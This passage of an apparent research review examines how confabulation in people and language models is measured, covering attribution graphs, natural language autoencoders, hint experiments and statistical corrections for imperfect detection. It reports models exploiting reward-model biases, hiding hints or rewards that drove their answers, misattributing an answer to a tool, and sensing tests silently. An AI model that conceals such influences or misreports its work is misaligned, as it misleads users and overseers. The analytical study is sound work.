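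Adding error nodes makes the outputs match on a given prompt but doesn't guarantee that the two models reach them by the same steps. Ameisen and colleagues therefore altered features in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew in later layers. Claims that one feature activates another soon afterwards are therefore safer than claims about long chains of steps.

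Testing the graph on the original model reduces this problem, but the tests are coarse. The researchers usually alter whole groups of features. They also try several layers and report the one with the largest effect, which makes the test more likely to confirm the graph. The way they make the change also guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features. They consider effects on the model's final output the most important evidence because these must come from the original model.

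Other parts of the computation are missing from the graph. Error nodes are unexplained, and on one deliberately garbled prompt they accounted for almost all of the computation. The graph also treats attention as fixed, which leaves a more systematic gap. When the model had to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph traced its answer, B, to features marking the text after that letter, but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

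This is a serious limitation for measuring confabulation, because most hint experiments use multiple-choice questions. If a professor's opinion changes an answer by directing the model's attention to option B, a standard graph may leave out the step that shows the opinion's influence.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, without a fixed standard that another team could apply. They chose their published examples from these successes, so the examples may not be typical. Even in the successful cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

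Labelling the features introduces further mistakes. Addition is an unusually easy case because the researchers could plot each feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The plots showed that they had mislabelled some features when relying on examples of text. They had labelled one feature as responding to any sum ending in 5, when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. There is no such complete set of examples for a feature labelled "expert opinion". If that feature actually responded to any quotation, an investigator could wrongly conclude that an expert had influenced an answer and that the model had failed to mention it.

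Atkinson and colleagues' overlap measure avoids this problem because it doesn't label features. It shows that deciding and reporting rely on the same parts of the network, but not what those parts represent.

### Several circuits for one answer

Two substitutes for the same model can produce different graphs for the same prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compared their usual substitute, in which a feature can affect many later layers at once, with one that treats each layer separately. They asked a model to complete the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". The layer-by-layer graph contained a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, and Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other. The usual graph merged the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer and didn't show the reinforcement. The average path was 3.7 steps long in the layer-by-layer graph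 and 2.3 in the usual one.

The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it would be wrong about the mechanism if the reinforcement also occurs in the original model. Completeness scores don't show which graph is right. For a different prompt, the two kinds of graph scored 0.80 and 0.78 on a measure of how much of the input to important features the graph explains, and 0.61 and 0.37 on a stricter measure that rewards complete paths from the prompt to the answer.

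This uncertainty matters only if the claim being tested is true of some of the possible circuits and false of others. An explanation that "Copenhagen" led the model to represent Denmark would probably pass on both graphs, but a claim about the number of steps would not pass on both.

The addition case is fairly secure because the model's explanation, that it carried a 1, looks false on three different accounts of how language models add. Nikankin and colleagues describe a collection of rules of thumb, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe separate calculations of remainders that combine to give the sum. Ameisen and colleagues discuss both accounts and consider their own findings broadly compatible with them. None of the three accounts, as they describe them, includes carrying a 1.

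A single graph can also contain several causes of different strengths. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answered "chocolate". Features representing the biases contributed only weakly to this answer, and a learned habit of mentioning chocolate whenever recipes came up contributed more. Yet suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

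An explanation that named only the habit would identify the larger contributor but omit another cause, and the answer would have been different without that cause. Before scoring the explanation, an investigator has to decide whether it must name the largest contributor, every decisive one, or both.

### Turning activations into text

Labelling features by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to generate readable descriptions automatically. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two modified copies of a model. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation from the original model and describes it in English. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

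They measure success by how much better the reconstruction is than always guessing the average activation:

score = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of the average)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The copies score about 0.3 to 0.4 after learning from another model's summaries of text, and between 0.6 and 0.8 after further training. These scores measure how well the activation survives translation into English and back, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70 percent of the statements are true.

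One of their tests comes close to checking a self-explanation. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, so a user could have wrongly assumed that the number came from the tool. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this account by showing that the earlier answer contributed more than the tool's result.

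The descriptions also contain many false statements, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulations. For example, a description for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. The verbaliser is describing another model's activation, not explaining its own behaviour, so such errors aren't confabulations in the sense used here. But they would mislead an investigator who used the descriptions as ground truth.

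The researchers found that statements about general themes were true more often than statements about specific details, and that statements were more reliable if they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. They recommend looking for recurring themes and confirming them by other methods. They could check only statements about the text the model had read, so statements about what the model was doing with that text may be either more or less accurate.

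### Identifying a state without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is a correct explanation. In its example, a description says that a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to recreate the activation from the words alone. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not lower the reconstruction score, and a description with a false claim about the state's purpose might score just as well.

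Changing the state in the original model could distinguish these descriptions. If the state softens bad news, suppressing it should make the model blunter, a prediction the reconstruction score does not test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did run some experiments of this kind. In one, they asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the edited descriptions back into activations, and used the difference to alter the model's state. The model then gave odd numbers more often.

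*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that the state affected the choice, but points out that the state could be a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards one kind of answer, rather than a belief about rewards. This distinction may not matter much for counting confabulations. If the model denied that the reward influenced its answer, comparing its answers with and without the reward would be enough to cast serious doubt on the denial.

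The objection is stronger when there is no outside check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to look for signs that a model regarded a conversation as a test without saying so. These signs were more common in actual tests than in ordinary use, and became less common when they made the tests more realistic. But the same pattern would appear if the model's state reflected artificial wording or benchmark format.

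The argument also relies on less convincing evidence. Removing true statements from a description harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, yet training didn't reduce the share of false statements. The paper concludes that training puts no real pressure on descriptions to be accurate. The pressure could instead have been too weak to have a visible effect, since the difference in harm was noisy and training penalised the verbaliser for moving far from its initial style.

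Natural language autoencoders produce hypotheses about a model's internal state, some of which researchers have confirmed by other means. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, describes it as turning "Claude's thoughts into text", a stronger claim than the research supports.

### When interpretability results become the answer key

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on the results of interpretability methods. They taught the models to answer three kinds of question about Llama-3.1-8B: what a feature responds to, how replacing an internal activation would change the output, and how removing part of the input, such as a hint, would change the answer.

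The answer keys differ in reliability. For hints, the researchers ran the model with and without the hint, so the correct answer didn't depend on a substitute network or a feature label. For features, they treated existing descriptions from a public database as correct.

The gold labels were imperfect. Li and colleagues tested descriptions by having another model use them to predict where each feature would be active, then correlating the predictions with the feature's actual activity. On a scale where 100 is a perfect correlation, the gold labels scored 43.3, and descriptions by a copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained on such labels scored 45.1. But when a language model judged how closely the trained copy's descriptions matched the gold labels, they scored only 76.2 out of 100. Some of that 24-point shortfall may therefore reflect faults in the labels.

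Li and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-8B described its own features better than Qwen3-8B did, which scored 70.3 for agreement with the labels. They take this as evidence of privileged access. But Llama-3-8B, a closely related model, scored 77.0, so the advantage may come from similarity between models, as Song and colleagues argued about models predicting their own behaviour.

Errors in the answer key can distort a confabulation rate in either direction. Suppose a model gives 100 yes-or-no explanations of whether a hint changed its answer, and 10 are false. If 20 percent of the labels are wrong, equally often for true and false explanations, the investigator will correctly flag 8 of the false explanations and wrongly flag 18 of the 90 true ones. The measured rate will be 26 percent instead of 10. In general, if c is the true rate and e is the share of wrong labels, the measured rate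 is

m = c(1 − e) + (1 − c)e

With the same labels, a true rate of 60 percent would appear as 56 percent. Random errors therefore make low rates look too high and high rates too low.

A model trained on the labels may also learn their mistakes. If it reproduced every label exactly, its measured confabulation rate would be zero even though 20 percent of its explanations were false. A model whose explanations followed its actual behaviour would appear to do worse. Guo and colleagues' experiment suggests that explanations can follow behaviour despite incorrect labels, since their model's explanations often matched its new behaviour when the training answers had become outdated.

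Scoring the model on new questions doesn't solve this if the same faulty method produced the new labels. For example, if an interpretability method regularly mislabels a quotation as an expert's opinion, the model can learn to make the same mistake on new questions. To detect this, an investigator would have to check some of the labels independently, by rerunning the model with the supposed cause removed or altering the relevant features in the original network.

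## Correcting the rates for unequal detection

Tests for confabulation miss some false explanations and flag some faithful ones by mistake. The rates of these two errors usually differ, and each may also differ between people and models. When the two rates are equal, a single figure is enough to work out how far the test distorts a result. An investigator who knows both rates can use the share of explanations the test flags to calculate the share that are really false.

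### The apparent rate and the true rate

A test's sensitivity is the share of real confabulations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of faithful explanations that it correctly passes. The apparent rate is the share of all explanations that it flags, rightly or wrongly. If c is the true rate, the apparent rate m is

m = sensitivity × c + (1 − specificity) × (1 − c)

The first term counts the confabulations the test catches, and the second counts its false alarms.

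Medical researchers face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive results is a bad estimate and worked out a correction. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by collecting the terms that contain c:

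m = c × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives

c = (m + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is how much more often the test flags a confabulation than a faithful explanation. If it is zero, the test flags both equally often, and its results contain no information about the true rate.

In an invented example, 40 percent of explanations are false in both people and models. The tests have the same specificity, but the one for people misses far more confabulations:

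| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 40% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Confabulations flagged, per 100 explanations | 12 | 36 |
| Faithful explanations flagged, per 100 explanations | 3 | 3 |
| **Apparent rate** | **15%** | **39%** |
| Corrected rate | 0.10 / 0.25 = 40% | 0.34 / 0.85 = 40% |

Without the correction, models would seem to confabulate more than twice as often as people.

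Poor specificity can also create a false gap by inflating a rate. Suppose the true rate is 20 percent, and a test has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. Out of 100 explanations, it flags 18 of the 20 confabulations and 24 of the 80 faithful explanations, for an apparent rate of 42 percent. If people also confabulated 20 percent of the time, the table's test for people would give an apparent rate of 10 percent.

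A hint test could easily have a specificity this low if it counted every omission as a confabulation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two error rates for a language model that marks answers as right or wrong. It shows that the apparent rate is too high when the true rate is below 75 percent and too low when the true rate is above 75 percent.

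### Why each group needs its own correction

Measuring a test's accuracy once and using the result for every group can make a comparison worse. In the example, using a sensitivity of 0.60 for both groups, halfway between the two real values, would give corrected rates of 18 percent for people and 62 percent for models, widening the false gap from 24 points to 44.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar effect in real data from two language models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But the language model that marked the answers was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen, and its marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the marks with the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind (95 percent confidence interval 19 to 49).

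Correcting each model separately gave a difference close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, so it multiplied small errors about elevenfold. Another method, which relies more directly on human-checked answers, correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead.

Those two language models answered the same questions and had the same marker. The methods for people and models differ much more, so there is even less reason to assume the same error rates.

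### The cost in precision

A correction widens the confidence interval as well as moving the estimate. If the investigator knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly and tests n explanations, the 95 percent interval is roughly

± 1.96 × √[m(1 − m) / n] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 200 explanations from each group in the first example, the apparent rates are uncertain by about 5 points for people and 7 for models. Dividing by 0.25 and 0.85 gives intervals of about ±20 points for people and ±8 for models. The difference between the corrected rates is uncertain by about 21 points, so the study might miss a real gap of 20 points. The investigator would need about 1,240 human explanations to estimate the human rate as precisely as 200 model explanations estimate the model rate.

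Investigators usually have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which is a collection of cases whose true status they already know. Edwards and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate when this is so:

[m(1 − m)/n + c² × se(1 − se)/k₁ + (1 − c)² × sp(1 − sp)/k₀] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here se and sp are the estimated sensitivity and specificity, k₁ is the number of known confabulations and k₀ is the number of known faithful explanations. With 50 of each, the intervals in the example grow to about ±32 points for people and ±10 for models.

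Collecting more explanations wouldn't remove this uncertainty. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) points out that the interval doesn't shrink to zero however many cases are tested, because the test's error rates remain uncertain. With unlimited human explanations and the same 100 calibration cases, the interval for people would still be about ±25 points.

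When confabulation is rare, an investigator also needs many explanations known to be faithful for calibration, because a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate can account for most of what the test flags. The same problem arises in medical testing. Edwards and colleagues describe a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 percent) tested positive for HIV. In a separate study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and correctly cleared 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected rate is 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from having checked the test on only 32 uninfected people.

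### When sensitivity is unknown

For human explanations, researchers seldom have a sensitivity to put into the formula. Many of the classic experiments, such as Nisbett and Wilson's group comparisons, don't even have a test that classifies individual explanations.

Even if an investigator has such a test and knows that its specificity is 0.95, an apparent rate of 15 percent is compatible with very different true rates:

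| Sensitivity | True rate |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.70 | 15% |
| 0.50 | 22% |
| 0.30 | 40% |
| 0.20 | 67% |
| 0.15 | 100% |

The apparent rate rules out some values of sensitivity and specificity. With this specificity, a sensitivity below 0.15 would require a true rate above 100 percent. Specificity can't be below 0.85 if the test does better than chance, because the false alarms would then push the apparent rate above 15 percent. Edwards and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible values and discarding impossible combinations. For people, the plausible range of sensitivities may be so wide that the corrected rate is not very informative.

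A test that flags nothing is even less informative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a language model reviewing conversations by commercial AI agents flagged no defects in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction then gives a rate of zero or less, whatever the sensitivity, so it can't recover any of the missed defects. A report that nobody confabulated could mean that nobody did, or that the test missed every case.

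Models are easier to test, but a sensitivity of 0.90 may be too generous for them. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compared ways of detecting unfaithful chains of thought in Llama and Qwen models. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so 0.50 is chance. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the correction's denominator, is therefore twice the balanced accuracy minus 1:

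| Detection method | Balanced accuracy | Correction's denominator | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals in the text | 0.533 | 0.066 | 15 |
| The model's output probabilities | 0.610 | 0.220 | 4.5 |
| The paper's new method | 0.743 | 0.486 | 2.1 |

With the first method, a 1-point error in the apparent rate becomes a 15-point error in the corrected rate. Experiments that plant a hint and rerun the model may detect more confabulation, because they provide better evidence of the cause. But these results show that access to a model doesn't guarantee an accurate test.

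### Bounds from unresolved explanations

So far, every explanation has been either flagged or passed, but an investigator can also leave some unresolved. Resolving more of the models' explanations than of people's also produces unequal detection. In another invented example, the investigator has 100 explanations from each group and makes no mistakes about the ones that can be resolved:

| | People | Models |
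|---|---|---|
| Resolved as false | 8 | 36 |
| Resolved as faithful | 12 | 54 |
| Unresolved | 80 | 10 |
| False share of resolved explanations | 40% | 40% |
| **Lowest possible rate** | **8%** | **36%** |
| **Highest possible rate** | **88%** | **46%** |

The rate is lowest if every unresolved explanation is faithful and highest if every one is false. The economist Charles Manski has developed this approach to missing data in general. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) shows that the width of the range equals the share of missing cases, here 80 and 10 percent.

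People's confabulation rate could therefore be anywhere from 38 percentage points below the models' rate to 52 points above it. Testing more explanations wouldn't narrow these ranges unless the investigator could also resolve a larger share of the explanations.

The 40 percent rate for both groups leaves out the unresolved cases, so it is correct only if unresolved explanations are false as often as resolved ones, an assumption statisticians call "missing at random". Manski argues that this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It is doubtful here too, because a specific reason is much easier to check than a vague one, and the two may not be false equally often.

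In Wu's choice blindness experiment, 182 justifications given after secret swaps contained no objection. Of these, 42 fit only the swapped reply, 69 fit only the original choice, and 71 were generic. If we count the first group as false and the second as faithful, the generic ones remain unresolved, so the confabulation rate is between 23 and 62 percent before allowing for mistakes in the labels.

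A weaker assumption can still narrow the range considerably. An investigator might have reason to believe that false explanations are easier to resolve than faithful ones, for instance because one contradictory choice can refute a stated rule, while supporting it takes many consistent choices. Unresolved explanations would then be false no more often than resolved ones, and the ranges in the invented example would shrink to 8 to 40 percent for people and 36 to 40 percent for models.

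*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) uses assumptions of this kind to estimate how many people had Covid-19 when only some had taken a test. It also allows for errors in the test, as a study of confabulation would need to. If we assumed instead that faithful explanations were easier to resolve, the range for people would be 40 to 88 percent.

Low sensitivity and unresolved explanations can be two descriptions of the same problem. If the investigator counted every unresolved explanation as faithful, the apparent rates would be 8 percent for people and 36 percent for models. If the true rate was 40 percent in both, the test's sensitivity would be 0.20 for people and 0.90 for models. Reporting the unresolved cases separately at least shows readers how much is unknown.

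### Estimating sensitivity with planted causes

The most direct way to estimate sensitivity is to apply the test to explanations already known to be false. Researchers can create such cases by planting a cause, for example by secretly swapping a person's choice or adding a hint to a model's prompt. Applying the same test to explanations known to be faithful gives an estimate of specificity. The person applying the test must not know which explanations are false and which are faithful.

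In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) did something similar with two small language models. They changed what a model treated as true, mostly by stating new facts in its prompt. One version might treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another might treat London as the capital. Both should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but "because Berlin is the capital" is a faithful explanation only for the first version.

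In one study, seven existing tests scored pairs of explanations, one faithful and one unfaithful. A test was right when it scored the faithful one higher, which random scoring would do half the time. No test did significantly better than chance on all four tasks with both models. The most reliable test, which rewords the chain of thought to see whether the answer changes, beat chance significantly in five of the eight comparisons. The test that inserts a word and checks whether the explanation mentions it scored zero in all eight.

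That zero overstates the test's weakness, because the scoring counts ties as failures and a test that can only pass or fail an explanation often gives the same result for both members of a pair. When Zaman and Srivastava gave one of the other tests a continuous score, its result on a fact-checking task rose from 0.008 to 0.824. Sensitivity and specificity would be a fairer benchmark for pass-or-fail tests, but the study doesn't report them.

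Planting the facts may not always have worked either. On the analogy task, the edited models assigned the supposedly faithful explanation a higher probability than the unfaithful one in fewer than half of cases. If some calibration labels are wrong, an investigator can't calculate sensitivity exactly. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows how to calculate a range of possible values instead and use it to bound the true rate.

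Even with accurate labels, the correction can be wrong, because the test may perform differently on planted cases and ordinary ones. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the calibration set has a different true rate, provided the test's errors depend only on whether a case is true or false. Confabulations don't seem to meet this condition. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that automatic measures failed to detect unfaithful reasoning when the model's answer was wrong. Of 340 chains of thought that human annotators marked as unfaithful, 233 (69 percent) led to wrong answers.

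Suppose a test catches 80 percent of unfaithful chains that lead to correct answers and 20 percent of those that lead to wrong ones. With that mixture of correct and wrong answers, its overall sensitivity would be about 0.39. An investigator who calibrated it only on correct answers would use 0.80 and estimate about half the true rate, even with no false alarms.

Explanations of swapped choices are the obvious calibration cases for people, but Johansson and colleagues found almost no difference in wording between these and explanations of real choices. The correction for a test based on wording would therefore have a denominator close to zero. Checking reasons against the swap itself doesn't help with ordinary choices, which involve no swap.

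### Estimating error rates without ground truth

Researchers can sometimes estimate error rates without knowing the truth about any individual case. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) does this using two imperfect tests, both given to everyone in two populations. The six unknowns are the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the true rate in each population. Each population provides four counts: people positive on both tests, only the first, only the second, or neither. As shares, these add up to 1, so each population contributes three independent numbers, for a total of six.

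If the tests make independent errors, the share of cases that both flag is

sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ × c + (1 − specificity₁) × (1 − specificity₂) × (1 − c)

The other shares have similar formulas, and solving them together gives two sets of values for the six unknowns. The tests do better than chance in one set and worse in the other, so the investigator has to rule one out.

Hui and Walter used results from two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated that 2.7 percent of the first group and 71.7 percent of the second had the disease, and that the first test missed 3.4 percent of cases and the second 3.1 percent. In a separate check on 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, the tests had missed 3.0 and 3.3 percent, respectively.

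For explanations, the two tests could be two graders, such as those that disagreed about Young's chains of thought, and the two populations could be answers to two kinds of question. The method has three requirements:

1. The true rates differ between the two populations.
2. Each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both.
3. Once we know whether an explanation is false, one test's error tells us nothing about whether the other test will also make an error.

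The first requirement is fairly easy to meet, for example by using weaker and stronger hints. But stronger hints may also be easier to detect, which would violate the second requirement. If the two populations are people and models, the second requirement assumes away the difference in detection that the investigator wants to measure.

Using three tests would avoid this. A single population would then provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns, so the investigator could analyse people and models separately. The tests' errors would still have to be independent, which is the hardest requirement to meet.

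Tests can make the same mistakes because they work in similar ways or because some cases are harder for all of them, as *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains. Two graders reading the same fluent explanation are likely to have both problems. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten language models that judged pairs of responses, and found an average correlation of 0.206 between their errors. This reduces ten judges to the equivalent of

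10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5

independent ones. Judges from different model families shared errors too, so choosing a varied panel didn't solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that better ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy, even when they could use the correct labels.

Errors that both tests share can also go unnoticed. Suppose 40 of 100 explanations are false, but 20 of these are so subtle that both tests flag them no more often than faithful ones. The tests each catch 90 percent of the other 20 and wrongly flag 5 percent of faithful explanations. If their errors are otherwise independent, Hui and Walter's method will count the subtle confabulations as faithful. It will estimate that 20 percent of explanations are false and that each test has a sensitivity of 0.90, when the real figures are 40 percent and just under 0.48. The method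 estimates six unknowns from six numbers, so no data are left to reveal the mistake.

*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* reports simulations in which wrongly assuming independent errors biased the results but was much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. That advantage isn't guaranteed for confabulation. In this example, treating either test as perfect would give a rate of 22 percent, slightly closer to the true 40 percent than the method's estimate. To find confabulations that every grader misses, an investigator needs evidence from outside the explanations, such as the subject's behaviour with and without the suspected cause.

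## How the selection of cases, subjects and models distorts the comparison

Even a test that never misjudges an explanation can give a misleading confabulation rate if investigators apply it to unusual cases. Correcting for sensitivity and specificity accounts for the test's errors but not for how investigators selected the explanations, so a perfectly corrected rate can still be wrong for explanations outside the study.

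### Trap cases and ordinary cases

A trap is a case in which the behaviour depends partly on something the subject is unlikely to recognise as a cause, such as the position of a pair of stockings or a planted hint. In an ordinary case, the main causes are ones the subject would naturally mention, such as price.

In an invented example, people and models both confabulate in 70 percent of trap cases and 10 percent of ordinary ones, and the investigators detect every false explanation. The human test contains far more traps than the model test:

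| | Traps | Ordinary cases | Confabulation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human test** | 90% | 10% | 63% + 1% = 64% |
| **Model test** | 50% | 50% | 35% + 5% = 40% |
| **Everyday use, either group** | 5% | 95% | 3.5% + 9.5% = 13% |

People appear to confabulate much more than models, although the two groups behave identically. Both tests also give several times the everyday rate.

Reweighting by case type removes the false difference. The investigator calculates a separate rate for each type of case, then combines the two in their everyday proportions:

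everyday rate = 0.05 × rate in traps + 0.95 × rate in ordinary cases

This gives 13 percent for both groups. If traps made up a fifth of everyday cases, the figure would be 22 percent for both, so a wrong guess about how common traps are would not change the comparison.

The guess matters more if people and models confabulate at different rates within a case type. Suppose people confabulate in 80 percent of traps and 8 percent of ordinary cases, while models confabulate in 60 percent of traps and 12 percent of ordinary cases. People then confabulate less than models overall if traps make up less than a sixth of cases, and more if traps make up a larger share.

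Reweighting also makes the estimates less precise, because they depend heavily on the ordinary cases. With 1,000 explanations per group, the human test in the first example includes only 100 ordinary cases. The 95 percent confidence interval around the reweighted rate is about ±6 percentage points for people and ±2.5 for models.

If a test contains only traps, reweighting can't recover the everyday rate. If the rate in traps is 70 percent and traps make up 5 percent of everyday cases, the everyday rate could be anywhere from 3.5 to 98.5 percent, because the rate in the other cases is unknown. Many experiments, including those on choice blindness, have this problem because they obtain ground truth by planting a cause.

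### Selection in studies of people

Nisbett and Wilson wrote that they chose their situations "in large part" because they expected people to be wrong about them. Choosing cases this way should make people look worse at explaining themselves than they usually are. But Nisbett and Wilson also said they were bad at choosing such situations. Most of the factors they expected to influence people had no effect, and many that they expected to have no effect mattered.

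This weakens the charge that they hand-picked their results, but it doesn't make the situations typical. They asked people about whichever detail they had varied, such as a list of word pairs or the noise of a power saw. If they had varied the price of the stockings instead, most shoppers would probably have named the right cause.

They also worried that earlier experiments had deceived people in ways that don't normally occur in daily life, and they used little deception themselves. Choice blindness experiments depend on such deception, because the experimenter secretly swaps what the participant chose, which shops don't do with their customers' purchases.

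A study's topic can also affect its result. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present, yet their participants persistently denied that the others had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson note that people may be highly motivated to deny this influence. Studies of such topics would produce more false denials, but some of these could be lies rather than confabulations.

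Researchers and textbook writers choose which results to pass on. A split-brain patient who invents a reason for pointing at a shovel makes a better story than one who says "I don't know", so the well-known cases probably make confabulation seem more common in these patients than it is.

Specialists' expectations are consistent with a literature that overstates people's errors. The decision scientists surveyed by Morris and colleagues expected people to report the weights they gave to attributes much less accurately than they did. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, predicting a correlation of only 0.32. The specialists may simply not have foreseen how many participants would rely on a single attribute, but participants who used several attributes also did much better than predicted. The specialists' predictions about choice methods were accurate, however, so they didn't underestimate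 people in every respect.

Other kinds of selection make people look better. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have "stacked the deck in favor of awareness", because repeated, low-stakes choices could encourage simple strategies that are easy to report. They add that the same features could have the opposite effect by making people pay less attention.

Excluding participants probably raises accuracy too. If the 63 people whom Morris and colleagues dropped from the first homes study had averaged a correlation of zero, including them would have lowered the mean from 0.80 to 0.63.

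### Selection in studies of models

Hint experiments mostly use misleading hints. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) gave three commercial models medical questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. The hint changed between 72 and 82 percent of their answers. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of the cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. Doctors who consult a model may sometimes suggest a wrong diagnosis, but not in every question, so these figures probably overstate how often the models' explanations leave out a decisive influence in ordinary use.

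The kind of hint also affects how often models acknowledge it, in a direction that is hard to predict. *Unspoken Hints* found that models acknowledged hints that appealed to their tendency to please the user, but tended to use leaked answers without saying so. With Sonnet as the grader, Young found the reverse. Models acknowledged an answer key obtained without authorisation more often than a professor's opinion.

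Investigators then usually discard every case in which the hint didn't change the answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) still uses this rule for one of its measures. Discarding these cases makes sense when testing whether a model reports a known influence, but it raises the apparent rate. In Young's experiment, the five hints changed about a third of the answers, and Sonnet graded 30 percent of the chains of thought behind those changed answers as failures. Those failures make up about 10 percent of all runs with one of these hints. The true rate across all these runs could be higher, because the experiment didn't test the other explanations for other kinds of error.

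Keeping only the cases where a hint changed the model's answer may also select the questions on which models explain themselves least faithfully. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning was more likely on questions where the model's initial belief was weak, and a hint presumably changes weakly held answers most easily.

### Testing models without planted hints

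In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on questions with no planted hint. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes.

In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. When the question was reversed, it again answered no, on the grounds that places on different continents aren't meaningfully south of each other. It gave this wrong answer in 126 of 200 attempts.

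The researchers collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. The rates ranged from 0.04 to 13.49 percent. Two of the models had also taken part in Chen and colleagues' hint experiments, with very different results:

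| | Didn't mention a hint that changed the answer | Unfaithful question pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning** | 75% | 0.04% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 61% | 0.37% |

This contrast exaggerates the effect of traps. The hint figures are shares of the answers that changed, while the others are shares of all pairs. The 50-point threshold also misses any bias that only occasionally changes an answer. Some pairs counted as unfaithful may be faithful, since changing the wording might change which facts a model recalls. Arcuschin and colleagues accept this possibility but note that models sometimes used the same facts in both answers and changed only the argument.

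The results also depended on which questions the researchers kept. Removing ambiguous questions, where the same answer to both versions could be reasonable, lowered the range of results from 3.2–19.6 percent to 0.04–13.5 percent. The remaining questions aren't a sample of everyday use, because the researchers generated them from a database of facts and left out matters of judgement, where false reasoning is harder to detect.

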